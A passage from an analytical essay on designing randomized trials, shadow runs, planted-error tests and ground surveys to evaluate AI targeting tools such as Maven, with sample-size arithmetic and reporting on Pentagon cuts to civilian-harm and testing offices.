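They also calculated which values of *c* would make someone prefer the judge to the score. The judge was better for anyone who considers an unnecessary demand for bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. For lower values, the data did not show which was better. An army could publish its results this way, so that a general and a human rights group could each apply their own value of *c*.

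A trial can also show when to offer advice. In Dane County, the best rule was to show the score only for people with high ratings and the flag for violence, and even that rule would have prevented about one mistake in 100 hearings. An army might find that its tool helps with strikes on artillery in open country but not with strikes on suspected militants.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose staff hit the wrong target in 4% of strikes without the tool, and organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

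*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 4% to 2%, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 decisions in each group. The trial therefore needs 2,280 decisions in total, and someone must establish the ground truth for each. To detect a fall from 4% to 3%, it would need about 5,300 in each group.

Investigators' mistakes raise these numbers sharply. If investigators misclassify 5% of sites in each direction, true wrong-strike rates of 4% and 2% will appear to be 8.6% and 6.8%. Most of the apparent wrong strikes will be investigators' errors, and the trial will need about 3,440 decisions in each group.

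At a thousand targets a day, a large campaign would produce 2,280 decisions in a few days. Finding out what was really at each place is the slow and expensive part.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the software processes live data while the staff work as before, and nobody who decides on strikes sees its output. The system records what it would have nominated or flagged, and investigators later compare those records with the facts about the targets. This measures the tool's accuracy in local conditions, against an enemy who may be using decoys, before anyone depends on it.

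It adds little cost beyond storage and the follow-up investigations. But it can't show how officers would use the advice, so it can't detect automation bias. Evaluators will also usually not know what was really at the places that the software nominated but the staff didn't strike.

When a tool is already in daily use, as Maven is, organisers can reverse the test by having a small cell judge a random sample of the same candidate targets without it. The system records the cell's decisions, but nobody acts on them. Each sampled target then has one decision made with the tool and one made without it, though by different people. But if the cell recognises a school an hour before a strike, the organisers must warn the commander. The warning needn't spoil the test if the system locks both decisions before anyone passes it on.

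### Blind re-review of old targets

Organisers can also take past targets whose true nature is now known and restore each file to its state before the decision. They then randomly assign officers to judge each file with or without the tool. This measures the tool's effect on identification and on the time each file takes.

Organisers can reduce the number of files needed by including a much higher share of wrong targets than a real list would contain. If officers approve 30% of wrong targets without the tool, about 120 wrong targets in each group, one with the tool and one without, would be enough to detect a fall to 15%. With 120 genuine targets also in each group, the test would have 480 files. At half an hour a file, it would take 240 hours, or about a week for six officers. However, officers may be more alert when half the targets are wrong than when one in 25 is.

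Hindsight is the main danger in testing a tool on past strikes. Any American targeting officer would recognise the Minab school, and a large language model's training data may include reports of a strike used in the test. The software should therefore use only data from before the decision, and a model whose training ended before then. The files on past strikes are also unrepresentative, because investigators mostly look into strikes that somebody complained about.

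### Planted schools and hospitals

The cheapest test is to plant errors in a mock target list and count how many the staff catch with and without the tool. Organisers take the file of a real school or hospital, give it a false entry like the one the Minab school had, and put it on the list among genuine military sites.

If a staff using the tool catches all of 59 planted errors, its true miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. A staff that missed 5% of such errors would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. If the staff misses one, organisers need 93 planted errors in total to support the same claim. To show a miss rate below 1%, they need 299 with none missed. Even a 5% miss rate may be too high, since a staff with that rate would on average approve one strike on a school or clinic if a list of 1,000 targets contained 20 of them.

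Catching every planted error also doesn't show that the tool helped, since a staff without it might do equally well. The test doesn't show how many such errors real target lists contain, and organisers can plant only errors they have thought of.

Staff who know that someone has planted errors will probably look harder. Airport security services avoid this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and a screener who misses one harms nobody. An army shouldn't put a real school on a live target list to test its staff, because a single software fault could cause an attack on the school. It should run the test on a training copy of the system that can't send orders, even if staff then know that it is a test.

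### Two staffs with the same scenario

Exercise organisers can give several staffs the same scenario and randomly choose which ones use the tool. To include the conditions that earlier exercises left out, they could start with a database that is a year out of date and add decoys and civilians who move around. An opposing team could try to fool the software. The scenario could also alternate quiet days with days when target nominations arrive faster than anyone can read them.

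The organisers can test how well each staff judges proportionality, as well as counting wrong strikes and missed targets. Legal advisers who don't know which staffs had the tool could grade each staff's reasons for accepting or refusing a risk to civilians.

The main drawback is that the test needs many staffs. Decisions within one staff tend to be similar because its members share a commander and habits. Suppose each staff makes 100 decisions, and 5% of the variation in mistakes comes from differences between staffs. The required number of decisions then grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. To detect a fall in the mistake rate from 4% to 2%, organisers would need 68 staffs with the tool and 68 without it, far more than an army could spare. They can reduce the number by having each staff do one scenario with the tool and another without it, in random order. They can also measure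 an outcome that the tool is expected to affect more, such as how many planted errors a staff catches.

### Introducing the tool in random order

A real campaign is the only place to measure whether a tool changes the number of strikes and the total harm. An army that can't equip every headquarters at once can randomly choose which ones get the tool first, then compare them with the headquarters still waiting. This has little downside if trainers are scarce and some headquarters would have waited anyway.

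The comparison is weak when there are few headquarters. The tool can be introduced at three headquarters in only six different orders, so chance alone would produce the most favourable result one time in six. With four headquarters there are 24 orders, and the chance falls to about 4%. Officers may also move between headquarters and bring habits they learned from the tool. It is largely too late to run this test on Maven, since every American combatant command has licences. But the Pentagon could still stagger new features, such as the one that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

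### Ground surveys after the war

A survey provides the ground truth that the other methods need. Organisers draw a random sample from the log of candidate targets, and teams visit the sites, examine the remains and interview people who lived nearby. The teams shouldn't know which strikes involved the tool. They should also visit sites that staff considered but spared, to count missed targets directly. Those sites may be easier to examine because the buildings are often still standing.

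If a team needs two days for each site, 20 teams would take 228 working days to cover 2,280 sites. By then residents may have cleared the rubble, witnesses may have moved away, and the government in charge may have coached those who remain. The government may also refuse entry. Iran would be unlikely to accept American surveyors, so an international body would probably have to do the work. The survey would also need a comparison group, set up during the war, to show what staff would have decided without the tool.

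| Design | Tool's accuracy on real targets | Effect on officers' decisions | Effect on number of strikes and total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Yes, mostly for places that staff attacked | No | No |
| Shadow cell without the tool | No | Yes, though different people decide | No |
| Blind re-review | Yes, for past targets | Yes, at low stakes | No |
| Planted errors | No | Only for the kinds of error planted | No |
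| Exercise with random assignment | No | Yes | Only in the scenario |
| Random order of introduction, with a ground survey | Partly | Yes | Yes |

An army could run the re-review and planted-error tests in weeks with a few dozen officers, so neither money nor time is a good reason to skip them before a tool enters service.

### What to log and what to fix beforehand

According to Oliverio, the ability to tell afterwards whether AI contributed to harm was among the concerns at the September 2026 hearing in Washington. Much of that depends on what the software stores. Besides the records discussed earlier (scores, cut-offs, model versions, and what each officer saw, for how long, and decided), a trial needs a log of:

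- whether the tool's advice was available for each candidate target, including those that staff or software rejected
- the date of each image and database entry behind a nomination
- each officer's first judgement, if the trial asks for one before the advice appears, and the reasons for the final decision
- what investigators later found at the site, and from what evidence

Organisers should also settle some matters before anyone sees a result:

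- what counts as a wrong target, and how much proof it takes
- the main measure, since a trial of a useless tool that tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect"
- how to treat staffs that borrow the tool when they shouldn't have it (the usual rule is to count them in the group that chance assigned them to)
- whether developers may update the model during the trial
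- which results would stop the trial early, and which would lead the army to restrict or withdraw the tool

The main measure should be wrong strikes per candidate target, reported alongside missed targets. The wrong-target rate (the share of strikes that hit the wrong target) can mislead even in a randomised trial, because it falls if the tool merely adds easy strikes.

Officials also need to commit to waiting for the trial's results. Dane County planned its trial carefully, but Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that judges would get the score in all eligible cases from January 2020. The summary of the final results, which showed no benefit, came four years later.

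### Randomising in combat

Many people will find it repugnant to let chance decide how carefully an army chooses whom to bomb. The people at risk can't consent, and most will never know about the trial. The law of war also requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and a commander who withheld a working warning about a school to preserve the trial's design would probably break that rule.

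Defenders of such trials can answer that nobody knows whether the tools help or harm. An army that introduces a tool everywhere at once exposes civilians to the same uncertainty and learns less. A human can also make the final decision in both groups, and Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their design works where the law requires this.

Withholding software at random to test it is much easier to justify when the software nominates or ranks targets, because it could plausibly make decisions worse, than when it only adds a warning. A trial could therefore randomly assign the nomination and ranking tools but leave every warning on. It could begin with fixed targets, where a slower decision is less likely to get soldiers killed.

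Choosing targets for review at random is also acceptable when a command has too few reviewers to check them all. Central Command's civilian harm team, cut to one person, could not have reviewed a thousand targets. A command that short of staff could send the riskiest targets to its reviewer and fill the reviewer's remaining time with targets drawn at random from the rest. No target would lose a review it would otherwise have had, and the command would learn how often a review changes a decision.

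### Keeping results secret

An army has good reason to hide some results. An enemy that learned a tool mistakes wooden guns for real ones under snow would build such decoys. But an overall figure, such as the share of hospitals planted in the trial that staff caught with and without the tool, would help an enemy little. An army could publish overall figures after a delay and keep the breakdown by terrain and object secret. A panel with security clearances could hold the trial plan from the start, so nobody could quietly drop an embarrassing measure.

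The Pentagon is instead restricting access to its weapons testing reports. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who independently reviews major weapons, must by law put annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the office has moved all its reports, including those that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for detailed descriptions of faults, but it doesn't justify hiding every finding.

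### Who would do the work

No armed force appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned AI advice to some real strike decisions and not others. US law requires some related work, including the annual testing reports, yearly figures on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but none of these requirements involves comparing decisions made with and without an AI tool.

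The offices that could make that comparison have shrunk. Military Times reports that the operational test office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept. The remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike.

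Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre. The inspector general later warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security argues that the Pentagon is breaking that law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash could lead to a partial restoration of what was cut.

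Software has taken over some of the civilian protection work lost to staff cuts. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. Truthout reports that troops also use Maven to assess where civilians are. An evaluation of Maven couldn't safely rely on those assessments, because they may share Maven's outdated entries.

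Official casualty figures are too incomplete to serve as ground truth. In its legally required report for 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths, all in Yemen (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). It did not visit sites or interview witnesses. Its figure is about 40% lower than Airwars' count of at least 258.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to fund evaluation support teams at the combatant commands, with experts from industry and universities. These teams could run shadow cells and re-reviews, but they would work alongside the people who develop and deploy the tools, so somebody else should decide what counts as a wrong target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend using new tools in real operations so that engineers get feedback. That would help engineers fix faults that users notice, but without a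 comparison group it wouldn't show whether the tools improve users' decisions.

In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of the joint targeting cycle at Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America. The public notice doesn't mention AI, but the evaluators could still examine part of the question by asking which target nominations came from software and what staff checked before approving them. They may struggle to find out who was harmed, because when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties, Southern Command replied that it had no infrastructure for handling such reports.
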